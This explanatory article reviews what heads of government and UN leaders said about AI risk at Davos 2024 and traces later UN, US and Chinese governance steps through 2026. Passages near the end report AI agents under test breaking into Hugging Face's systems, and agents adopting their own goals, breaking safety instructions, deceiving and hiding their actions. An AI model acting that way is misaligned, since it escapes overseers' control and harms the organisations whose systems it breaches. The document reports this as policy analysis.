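# What Heads of Government and UN Leaders Said about AI Risk at Davos 2024

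## What was Davos 2024, and who spoke there about AI?

The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a Swiss organisation that brings political and business leaders together every January in Davos, a mountain town in eastern Switzerland. Its 54th Annual Meeting ran from 15 to 19 January 2024 under the theme "Rebuilding Trust". ChatGPT had been public for a little over a year, and several of the politicians who spoke there discussed the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and who should control it. They included the Secretary-General of the United Nations, China's premier and the President of the European Commission.

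The World Economic Forum has no authority over any state. In its outline of the 2024 meeting, it offered "open and constructive dialogue" and a joint search for solutions. Participants don't sign treaties or vote on laws there. A leader's promise in Davos binds nobody, including the leader's own government, until a legislature, a ministry or a separate negotiation makes it enforceable.

Most participants at Davos are business people. In *Rebuilding Trust* (2024), published on 9 January, the World Economic Forum said it expected more than 2,800 participants, including about 1,600 business leaders and more than 60 heads of state and government. The final total was close to 3,000 (World Economic Forum, 2024), though *Over 50 heads of state and government attended Davos 2024* (Feingold, 2024) puts the number of leaders lower than expected. Heads of government who speak at Davos are partly addressing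 investors, which probably helps explain why so many of the speeches discussed both AI's dangers and its commercial promise.

AI was one of the meeting's four official themes, under the heading "Artificial Intelligence as a Driving Force for the Economy and Society". Whiting (2024) wrote in *From Sam Altman to António Guterres*, a round-up of quotations for the Forum's website, that "barely an hour at Davos passed without mention" of it. The leaders' own speeches focused less on AI. Feingold's summary of them for the same website mentions AI only under the Spanish prime minister and the French president. It highlights the Chinese economy for Li Qiang of China and the climate for António Guterres of the UN.

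### The speakers

Seven political figures matter most for what governments and the UN said about AI that week.

| Speaker | Office | Day | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Qiang | Premier of China | 16 January | Special address, the first of the meeting |
| Ursula von der Leyen | President of the European Commission, the EU's executive | 16 January | Special address, then a question from the host |
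| Jake Sullivan | US National Security Advisor | 16 January | Special address |
| António Guterres | Secretary-General of the United Nations | 17 January | Special address |
| Pedro Sánchez | Prime Minister of Spain | 17 January | Prepared remarks, then a discussion with the Forum's president, Børge Brende |
| Emmanuel Macron | President of France | 17 January | Special address |
| Antony Blinken | US Secretary of State | 17 January | Conversation with Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist |

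A special address is a leader's speech in the Forum's main hall, often followed by questions from the host. *Ursula von der Leyen's speech to Davos in full* (von der Leyen, 2024) is a typical example. Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder and chairman, introduced her as "a beacon of inspiration" and had time for only one question afterwards. He asked about trade with China, so all her remarks on AI came from the speech itself. This format is comfortable for speakers because the host who questions them also invited them, and reporters in the hall cannot ask follow-up questions. Blinken's format was somewhat less comfortable because he spoke with a journalist.

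"Heads of state" is a loose label for these seven speakers, because only Macron was a head of state in the strict sense of the person who formally represents a country. Li and Sánchez ran governments, but China's head of state was President Xi Jinping and Spain's was King Felipe VI. Von der Leyen led the executive of the 27-state European Union, and Guterres led the United Nations, whose members decide what it may do. Sullivan and Blinken worked for President Joe Biden, who was not among the speakers. Sullivan was an adviser and did not run a department.

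Many other people at Davos also talked about AI. Whiting quoted ten of them, but only von der Leyen, Guterres and Li appear in the table. The other seven included the chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft, a Rwandan minister, and a Swiss state secretary who launched an international network for AI research that week.

### Prepared texts, spoken words and press summaries

What a leader "said at Davos" can mean several things. The leader's office may publish the text of a speech, sometimes before the speech begins. This text is good evidence of what the office approved, but the speaker may skip or add a paragraph. A recording or transcript preserves what the audience heard. Answers to a host's questions are also on the record, though they are usually unscripted. They may reveal more about how the speaker thinks, but they carry less weight as settled policy. Press summaries are the least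 direct source, because an editor has chosen and trimmed the sentences and may have joined remarks from different moments.

Wording can differ even between the Forum's own publications. In the transcript, von der Leyen called for people "to drive global collaboration"; the World Economic Forum's *European Commission President Outlines Vision for Collaboration in Face of Polarization* (2024), a press release from the same day, quotes the verb as "deepen". That difference is unimportant, but exact wording can matter a good deal with a phrase like "existential threat", which strictly means a danger to humanity's survival or long-term future and which politicians often use for anything very grave. It matters whether a speaker's office wrote such a phrase beforehand or the speaker came up with it in conversation. Where a speaker did not use English, an interpreter or translator chose the English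 words.

### The Global Risks Report 2024

The World Economic Forum publishes a ranking of global risks shortly before each Annual Meeting, and von der Leyen opened her January 2024 address with that year's ranking. *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) is based mainly on a questionnaire that 1,490 people answered between 4 September and 9 October 2023. They scored the severity of 34 risks from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum then ranked the risks by average score.

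| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1 | 5 |
| Extreme weather events | 2 | 1 |
| Cyber insecurity | 4 | 8 |
| Technological power concentration | 12 | 12 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 29 | 6 |

The respondents ranked false information first among near-term risks and the harms of AI itself near the bottom, but they ranked AI 23 places higher for the longer term. They also chose up to five risks each that they thought were most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024. Extreme weather was the most common choice, at 66%, followed by AI-generated misinformation and disinformation, at 53%.

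The first row of the table covers false information from any source, including AI. The questionnaire's definition takes in any persistent false information that spreads widely through media networks and breeds distrust "in facts and authority", so a respondent who worried about state television or old-fashioned rumour would also have given it a high score. The World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), a short article for a general audience, encouraged readers to see the result as a verdict on AI. It tied the rise of misinformation to generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content.

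The AI category, by contrast, is too broad. The Forum defined it as the negative consequences, intended or not, of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. Respondents who gave a risk the top score of 7 were asked what specifically worried them. The concerns the Forum lists for AI, presumably drawn from those answers, include job losses, bias, cyberattacks, AI in weapons and the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn any task a human can. Two people could therefore both answer "6" while worrying about entirely different things. The Forum was more specific in its chapter on AI, where it judged the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems to be the most severe military risk, with "potentially existential consequences".

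The ranking is a poll of opinion among people the Forum already knew, not a measurement of risk. Von der Leyen attributed it to "the global business community", but only about 48% of respondents came from the private sector, and 12% came from governments. Respondents estimated how severe each risk would be, but not how likely. The ranks also don't show how far apart the risks were, so sixth place may be barely ahead of tenth. The ranking can't be compared with the previous edition's to see how opinion on AI had changed, because until 2023 the Forum grouped AI with quantum computing, biotechnology and geoengineering. The survey does show what a well-connected group was worried about in the autumn of 2023, which is useful because the leaders at Davos were speaking to much the same group.

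The respondents also chose up to three remedies they trusted for each risk. For AI, 51% chose research and development. Global agreements were less popular for AI than for ten other risks, for each of which at least 55% of respondents chose them.

### AI policy in January 2024

In the eleven weeks after the survey closed on 9 October 2023, governments and the UN produced five texts on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. In January 2024, only the American text had legal force.

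China moved first when Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October at a summit on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In the full text, the ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China asked that AI stay under human control, objected to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

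Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. Under section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to make developers of the most powerful models report their training activities, security measures and safety test results. Until officials set a better threshold, the requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The 90 days ended on 28 January, so the companies' first reports were not yet due during Davos. The order's list of dangerous abilities includes evading "human control or oversight" by deception. This is a form of what researchers call loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

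Two days after the signing, the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including China, the United States, France and Spain, agreed to a joint statement there, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The statement recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". The EU and every government with a speaker in the table above had therefore acknowledged the possibility of catastrophic harm eleven weeks before Davos.

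The Bletchley commitments were modest. The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records support for a scientific report on the state of AI under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Fewer countries agreed, along with leading companies, that governments should test new models before release. Some participants suggested going further, by turning voluntary commitments into law or presuming a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. The summit left those ideas for later meetings in South Korea and France.

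Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a political deal on the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, in Brussels on 8 December 2023. The European Parliament's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, described the deal as provisional, and both sides still had to adopt the text formally. Von der Leyen called the deal "a historic moment" in the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law was nearly finished when she came to Davos five weeks later.

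The newest of the five texts was *Governing AI for Humanity*, an interim report published in December 2023 by a UN advisory body of AI experts. Guterres had appointed the body in October, and the participants at Bletchley had welcomed its potential role. The report proposed guiding principles for international AI governance and listed the functions that institutions would have to perform, but left the choice of institutions to a final report due later in 2024.

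## What did the UN's leaders warn about, and what did the UN do next?

António Guterres raised AI almost at the start of his special address on 17 January 2024, but gave it only a few paragraphs. The speech also covered climate change, the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, and the debts of poor countries. According to *At Davos Forum, Secretary-General Warns of Global Norms Collapsing*, the UN's record of the speech, Guterres said the world seemed "powerless to act together" against two "serious, even existential threats", runaway climate change and the runaway development of AI "without guard rails".

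### From climate change to AI

Guterres said in his speech that governments, the media and the leaders in Davos discussed climate and AI exhaustively, yet the world had no effective global strategy for either. He blamed geopolitical divisions. To show that rivals can cooperate, he pointed to the Cold War, when arms control and nuclear hotlines made a dangerous world more predictable. Many of those systems had since decayed, and some analysts expected a world too divided to respond to any global threat. Guterres thought countries could avoid this by strengthening their shared institutions and giving developing countries more say in them. The Security Council, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and other existing institutions were about 80 years old, and he hoped a UN summit that September would take up their reform.

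The comparison with climate change is looser than he made it sound. Governments broadly know what they have to cut to slow global warming, and they argue about how fast and at whose expense. In January 2024 they had no agreed equivalent for AI. Geopolitical division also can't fully explain the weak response to AI. Eleven weeks earlier, China and the United States had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized that the harm could be catastrophic but committed them to very little.

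Guterres also didn't make clear what he meant by "existential" when he spoke about AI. For climate change, he described how disaster could come about: rising emissions, three degrees of warming, melting glaciers, droughts and floods. For AI, he named several harms but didn't explain how they could lead to disaster. He said that each new version of generative AI raised the risk of "serious unintended consequences", that AI would very likely worsen inequality, and that companies were disregarding human rights, privacy and the effects on society. Inequality and lost privacy are serious, but they don't threaten humanity's survival, and "unintended consequences" could mean almost anything. "Runaway" might suggest loss of control, but he also used it for the climate, where it means that nobody is restraining the process. He was probably using "existential" to say that AI belonged among the world's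 top priorities, and the phrase "serious, even existential" let him avoid committing fully to the stronger word.

The Forum's summaries removed that room for interpretation. In its press release on the speech, the World Economic Forum (2024) wrote only of "existential threats", and in her round-up of quotations, Whiting wrote of a single "existential threat" posed by AI. Readers who saw only these versions could easily have thought that the head of the UN believed AI might wipe out humanity.

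His requests were mild by comparison. Guterres asked governments to work urgently with technology companies on risk management frameworks for current AI, and on monitoring and reducing future harms. He wanted a "systematic effort" to widen access to AI so that developing economies could benefit. He asked the companies, which had most of the expertise and money, to help develop a "networked and adaptive" model of governance. He wanted the UN to have "a central convening role", which meant bringing people together, well short of regulating them. Although Guterres had cited arms control as a model, he did not propose a treaty on AI, a limit on its development or an inspection body.

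### "Reckless" or "clear" disregard

The most widely reported line of the speech exists in two versions. The Forum's website has one text of the speech (Guterres, 2024, in *Davos 2024*), and the UN's record differs from it in several places.

| Passage | Forum's website | UN record |
|---|---|---|
| Whom he accused | "Powerful tech companies" | "some powerful tech companies" |
| What he accused them of | "a reckless disregard" for rights, privacy and social impact | "a clear disregard" for the same |
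| Effect of AI | "very likely to worsen inequality" | "very likely to worsen inequality in the world" |
| Global Digital Compact, a planned UN agreement | No mention | Two lines in favour of it |

The UN record is almost certainly closer to what he said, because it reads like speech. He repeats himself in the greeting, adds that the world's five richest men "are men", and stumbles in his closing appeal, urging the audience "to influence to prevent further damage", where the Forum's text has the tidier "use your influence". A second UN copy, *Special Address to the World Economic Forum* (2024), from UNRIC, the organisation's information centre for Western Europe, has the same stumble and the same "clear disregard". Neither UN copy is labelled "as delivered", so this is an inference from the wording, and a recording would settle it.

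The Forum's version looks like a shortened prepared text. It includes the line that "many of these systems" have eroded, but not the passage about arms control and nuclear hotlines that the line refers to in the UN record. So Guterres did not necessarily improvise everything that appears only in the UN record.

Headlines tended to use the harsher version. The Irish Examiner and Echo Live both ran *Big tech firms recklessly pursuing profits from AI, warns UN secretary general*, and Echo Live's article quoted "reckless disregard". *Big Tech profits from AI with disregard for rights* (2024), from the Italian news agency ANSA, used "reckless" only in the text. Computer Weekly's *UN chief blasts AI companies for reckless pursuit of profit* used "clear disregard" in the article. Common Dreams, an American news site, quoted the milder wording in full. Reporters who wrote "reckless" had probably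 worked from the prepared text.

The difference matters because "reckless" implies that a company knows about a danger and goes ahead anyway, while "clear disregard" doesn't imply that it knows. "Some" also narrows the accusation from the whole group to unnamed members of it. Guterres may have softened the line on purpose or just been speaking loosely from his notes. Either way, it was harsh for an audience full of business leaders.

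### What the companies said

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft spoke in other sessions that week and were not replying directly to Guterres, but Altman came close to contradicting him. Guterres had said that every new version of generative AI made serious unintended consequences more likely. According to Whiting, Altman said his company had its "own nervousness" but that the only way to manage it was "to put the technology in the hands of people". Society and the technology would then develop together, with constant feedback and correction. Computer Weekly reports that he also thought gradual release would give institutions time to work out regulation and "put some guardrails in place", and that he accepted a duty to seek society's views on the values and safety limits built into AI systems.

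Guterres saw each release as a new risk, while Altman saw it as a source of safety information. Altman's argument works best for harms that show up early and are reversible, such as a chatbot giving bad advice. It is much weaker for a harm that can't be undone the first time it happens, which is what "existential" is supposed to mean. The argument also suits a company that earns money from releasing products, though that doesn't make it wrong.

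Nadella accepted more of the criticism. He told Klaus Schwab that developers had to consider unintended consequences along with the benefits, "as opposed to waiting for the unintended consequences to show up", and that the world would no longer tolerate companies that had not thought through "safety, equity and trust". He and Altman described how a responsible company should behave, while Guterres had claimed that some companies were not doing so. Echo Live reported that the companies generally defended themselves by saying they were building systems to stop criminals and other bad actors from using AI, but Guterres was complaining about the conduct of the companies themselves.

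### Jobs, inequality and access

Guterres based his claim about inequality on an IMF study of AI and employment published that Monday. Gita Gopinath, the IMF's second-in-command, summarised it in a session on banking. Whiting quotes her as saying that 40% of the world's workforce is "exposed to AI", which "doesn't mean it's a bad thing". About half of the exposed workers would become more productive, while the other half "will have a hard time", perhaps through lower wages or job losses.

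The IMF sorted employment in different groups of countries by exposure and complementarity. A job is exposed if AI can do a good part of its tasks, and its complementarity is the degree to which AI helps the worker instead of replacing them. A doctor who reads scans faster with AI has an exposed job with high complementarity, while a clerk who only handles routine correspondence has one with low complementarity. On Gopinath's figures, AI stands to help roughly a fifth of the world's workers and hurt another fifth. These are estimates of whose work AI could change, not a forecast of unemployment.

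AI could widen the gap between workers in one country, or between rich and poor countries. Gopinath's winners and losers are mostly workers. Guterres seems to have had countries in mind too, since he used the words "in the world" and asked for wider access. The two gaps need different remedies, because cheap access to AI in Kenya would not help a clerk in Ohio whose employer no longer needs her.

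Gilbert Houngbo, head of the International Labour Organization, the UN's agency for work, was calmer and did not expect "an employment apocalypse". He said AI would eliminate millions of jobs, create millions and change many others, so the priority was retraining. His view is compatible with Gopinath's, because a fifth of workers could fare badly even if the total number of jobs stayed the same. Hadi Partovi, founder of the education charity Code.org, said people were more likely to lose their jobs to somebody who knew how to use AI than to a machine. If he was right, who gained from AI would depend largely on education.

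Two officials worried that poor countries would get too little AI. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, said AI was more of an opportunity than a challenge for the Global South (broadly, developing countries), but that people there needed digital skills and cheaper devices. Alexandre Fasel, a Swiss state secretary, was concerned that many countries lack computing power and other resources. He warned that AI "could become a driver of inequality", and launched the International Computation and AI Network to develop and test models for humanitarian aid and the UN's development goals. Guterres's fear of runaway development was a different concern, and a policy that slowed AI everywhere could worsen poor countries' lack of access. Guterres raised both concerns in one speech but did not say how to balance them.

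### The Global Digital Compact

In January 2024 Guterres said that a Global Digital Compact would help to connect more people to the internet, share data and build digital public goods. He did not link it to the control of AI, but the version member states adopted in September covered that as well. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* records that the Compact committed states to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on how to govern it.

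Both ideas fitted the work of Guterres's advisory body, whose interim report had appeared shortly before Davos. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel directly to one of the body's recommendations. Mills (2026) reports in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that the body had also found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, had no representation in seven major AI governance initiatives. This is the best argument for involving the UN. Smaller groups of rich countries can agree faster, but most of the world then has no say in the result.

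Guterres returned to Davos on 22 January 2025 and, in *Secretary-General's Special Address at the World Economic Forum*, called the Compact "the first universal agreement on the governance of AI". He said it provided for the panel, the dialogue and a network to help developing countries build their skills. None of these can make rules for developers. He again placed AI beside climate change, and this time explained what he meant by an existential threat, saying the two "threaten to upend life as we know it". He had just spoken of nuclear annihilation, but the dangers he listed were again less than existential: deception, disruption of economies and labour markets, loss of trust in institutions, "chilling effects on the battlefield" and deeper inequality.

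Guterres criticized the fossil fuel industry and financial firms retreating from their climate promises that day, but he did not repeat his attack on technology companies. A UN copy of the speech, Guterres (2025), *Guterres al Forum Economico Mondiale*, is labelled "As Delivered", so the wording is not in doubt this time. Børge Brende's questions afterwards were mostly about the Middle East and the Security Council, and Guterres said nothing more about governing AI.

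### The scientific panel

The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025 in a single resolution, adopted by consensus despite considerable disagreement. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that those countries wanted governments to have some influence over the panel's administration and membership. Richer countries firmly opposed this, and the negotiators settled on a vague text that did not say how the panel would make its own rules.

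Consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The appointments passed 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting no and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Support was broad, although 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The panel's members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

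The panel works differently from its obvious model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments help to choose the climate panel's questions and approve its summaries, and a full cycle of reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year and needs no government's approval. This lets it keep up with the technology better and speak more freely, but governments can also more easily ignore findings they have not approved. The Council on Foreign Relations article raises a doubt about the panel's independence, since four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

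The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, after only three months' work. Its central warning, as given on the report's web page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also said that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, highlighted the finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months.

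Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, was far more specific than Guterres was in 2024. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he cites growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. He said science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". That statement does not imply that catastrophe is likely.

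The fullest account of one way AI could lead to catastrophe was a short brief, published on 21 September, about an incident that summer. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release on the brief, Bengio names three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred in a real system outside a laboratory.

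The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Stopping this incident therefore didn't show that people could control more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring. These concerns finally gave some substance to the word Guterres had used two and a half years earlier, though the panel's thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

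The panel has been less blunt than Guterres about who is responsible. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the preliminary report defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who develop and train it. He concedes that one passage attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, but thinks much of the rest of the report undermines that passage. The September brief partly meets his objection, because the training methods and neglected security it describes are choices made by people in companies.

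### The Global Dialogue and the November vote

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. At the opening, Guterres set out four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity-building and transparency (王, Xinhua, *首届“人工智能治理全球对话”聚焦机遇与合作*, 2026). He also asked for a global governance mechanism and for any future agreement to put safety, especially children's safety, first (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). Participants called for a move from abstract ethics to practical measures.

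They disagreed on what those measures should protect. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars compared the written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay grounded their positions in international human rights law. The main bloc of developing countries, which speaks together with China, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The scholars also found very little in the statements about where states might deal with AI as a threat to peace or security. They thought real commitments were most likely on universal access to the technology, which is close to what Ingabire and Fasel had wanted in 2024.

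Neither body has power over companies or states. The panel summarises existing research, and its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can say that safeguards are failing but cannot prescribe what governments should do about it. Its mandate also excludes military AI, even though the panel now suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and does not change existing arrangements among smaller groups of countries. Neither body's remit covers the risk management frameworks that Guterres requested at Davos.

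By late November 2026, even the UN's convening role was in dispute. A General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would affirm that the UN brings countries together to discuss non-military AI in development, and it also addressed support for the panel and the Dialogue. Many of the American allies that had backed the panel in February now sided with the United States.

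Their reasons were narrower than a reader might infer from the numbers. The EU objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to steer a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. These countries no longer trusted a Russian text about the panel, though they had not turned against the panel itself. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027.

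## What did China and the United States say about controlling AI?

Li Qiang aimed his Davos speech mainly at investors. The text on the World Economic Forum's website mentions AI once, listing it with cloud computing, big data and blockchain among the technologies that China was applying "at a faster pace". The Forum's press release on the speech, *Chinese Premier Li Qiang Lays Out Proposals for Rebuilding Global Trust* (2024), does not mention AI.

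Li made his remarks on the dangers after the speech, in reply to Klaus Schwab. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) wrote in its summary that Li answered Schwab's questions on AI governance and other topics "after the address". AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, also reports this and adds that Schwab had asked what role China would play in governing AI globally.

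Li made these remarks in reply to a question, but some press reports placed them in his speech. Whiting, writing for the Forum itself, said he made them "in his special address", and the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder said "in a speech". Li may well have prepared for the question, since Concordia AI calls his reply lengthy, but he and his officials left the risks of AI out of the speech itself.

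### Li's answer

Li told Schwab that people loved ChatGPT but that it had also caused "surprises and fear in certain quarters". He called AI a "double-edged sword" that could speed up science and industry but posed "risks to security and ethics". He said humans must control the machines and not the other way round, according to Caixin's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024). He wanted a red line in AI development that nobody may cross. He also said AI should benefit most of humanity and not a small group, and that countries should work together on it without "camp-based division or confrontation".

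The English versions of his answer differ slightly. Business Recorder has "the overwhelming majority of mankind" where Concordia AI has "overall majority". The Chinese foreign ministry's English summary says that AI should be people-centred and inclusive, with "good governance", but it mentions neither the red line nor human control of machines. A one-paragraph summary has to omit something, but the ministry would hardly have left out the red line if it had been a new Chinese commitment.

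Concordia AI concluded that Li had revealed no new policy. He had cited two expert committees in Shanghai, but the city had set up the one on AI strategy by 2019 and the one on ethics by 2022. Li led Shanghai from 2017 to 2022, and Concordia AI wondered whether he was signalling a personal interest in the city's AI work.

### What "human control" and a "red line" could mean

Li defined neither term, and "human control" has several meanings that aren't very compatible. When an army uses AI to choose targets, an officer who approves every strike is formally in control, but her approval means little if she has ten seconds to give it and can't check the AI's reasoning. AI safety researchers usually mean being able to correct or stop a system even when it pursues a goal nobody intended. That kind of control doesn't prevent the people who have it from misusing the system, since it would also follow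 a criminal's instructions.

In China, control also has a political meaning. The government's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", so officials in Beijing could regard a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party as a failure of control, though few people in Washington would. Li's contrast between humans controlling machines and machines controlling humans is closest to what the researchers mean by control, but a government could agree with his sentence while having any of these meanings in mind.

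The red line is vaguer still. A useful one needs a named act or ability, a way to tell when a developer is getting close to it, and a consequence for crossing it. Li's answer included none of these. The term could cover a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, which would barely affect AI companies, or a ban on training models above a certain size, which could halt their main business.

Eight weeks after Davos, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and tried to be more exact. One red line they proposed was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. But if engineers let AI agents work on a training method for a week and then adopt the result, it is still unclear whether they have approved every improvement or only the last one.

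Li could have been more specific, because people close to his government already were. According to Concordia AI, a December 2023 white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, discussed loss of control, autonomous weapons, and the possibility that AI could worsen chemical, biological or nuclear dangers. Concordia AI thought these were among the first such discussions in Chinese think tanks, though they relied largely on foreign sources. Two days after Li spoke, the industry ministry published a draft plan for 50 new AI standards by 2026, some of them on safety. Standards are less dramatic than a red line, but companies can at least test their products against them.

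### "Restrict or contain"

In the third of his five proposals, Li made a complaint that bears directly on AI. He said the fruits of science should not become "a means to restrict or contain the development of other countries", and he asked for an "open, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for technology. He named no country, but the obvious target was the United States, which had imposed export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Export controls are government limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad.

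Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Advisor, defended those controls in Davos the same afternoon without mentioning Li. He described a "small yard and a high fence", according to the White House transcript, meaning strict protection for a small number of technologies. The restrictions covered the most advanced chips, supercomputing and the tools for making advanced chips, because weapons of mass destruction, hypersonic missiles and autonomous weapons depend on them. He pointed to a broad exemption for commercial chips and said "these tailored measures are not a technology blockade".

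That was a fair description of trade between the two countries, since most goods and most chips were unaffected, but it was much less convincing for AI. Companies use the most advanced chips to train the most capable models, and the same chip can serve a weather forecaster, a chatbot company or a weapons laboratory. An exporter can't tell afterwards which of these it has supplied, so a rule meant to stop the weapons laboratory stops the chatbot company too. Sullivan had been franker in September 2022, when he said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Holding China back in AI was therefore at least part of the policy, as Li implied, though he did not address the military reason for it.

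Sullivan spent one sentence of his speech on the risks of AI. He said the United States and China would launch a dialogue "aimed at minimizing and managing the risks of artificial intelligence", which followed from Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping in California two months earlier. He did not say which risks. Børge Brende's questions afterwards were about the Red Sea, Gaza, Ukraine and the world order.

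Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, was more optimistic about AI and even less specific about its dangers. He came to the subject only near the end of his conversation with Thomas Friedman, according to Rev's *Antony Blinken addresses the World Economic Forum Transcript*, a commercial transcript with some mishearings. He said AI could speed up progress on the UN's development goals by helping with food, energy and climate change. He had noticed that the people most excited about AI tended to live outside rich countries. Blinken worried that technology had let small armed groups cause "an extraordinary amount of trouble" for states, and that people had abused information technology to spread denial of the Hamas attack of 7 October. He did not connect either worry to AI. When he listed what Biden and Xi had achieved, he named military communications and action on fentanyl but not the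 AI dialogue.

Jeremy Hunt, the British finance minister, made the fullest case for that dialogue. He argued on a panel that AI would be a "force for bad" if it became a tool in a superpower arms race, and that talking to China about common ground was one way to avoid this, according to Caixin's *China Looms Large Over AI Discussions at World Economic Forum* (2024).

### Talks and resolutions in 2024

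Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January, and they agreed to hold the promised talks in the spring. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May for the first dialogue between the two governments devoted to AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure". The two sides still disagreed as they had at Davos, and they announced no agreement on risk. They did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

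The two governments cooperated more at the UN, where each led a resolution that the General Assembly adopted without a vote. The American text, adopted in March, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and said that human rights apply to it. China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese text on helping developing countries build up their own AI abilities. The Chinese text also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, much as Li had in Davos. General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and both of these left out military AI, so the two governments could support each other's texts without giving up much.

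The most concrete result of the year came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a red line in the full sense because it names a particular act, and it uses human control in its simplest meaning, that a person decides. It was easy to accept because neither government had any known plan to hand that decision to a machine. The two leaders did not agree on a way to verify the commitment, and it does not cover AI systems that advise the person who decides. Under the Lima wording, a president who trusted such a system's false warning of incoming missiles would still be in control.

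### China since Davos

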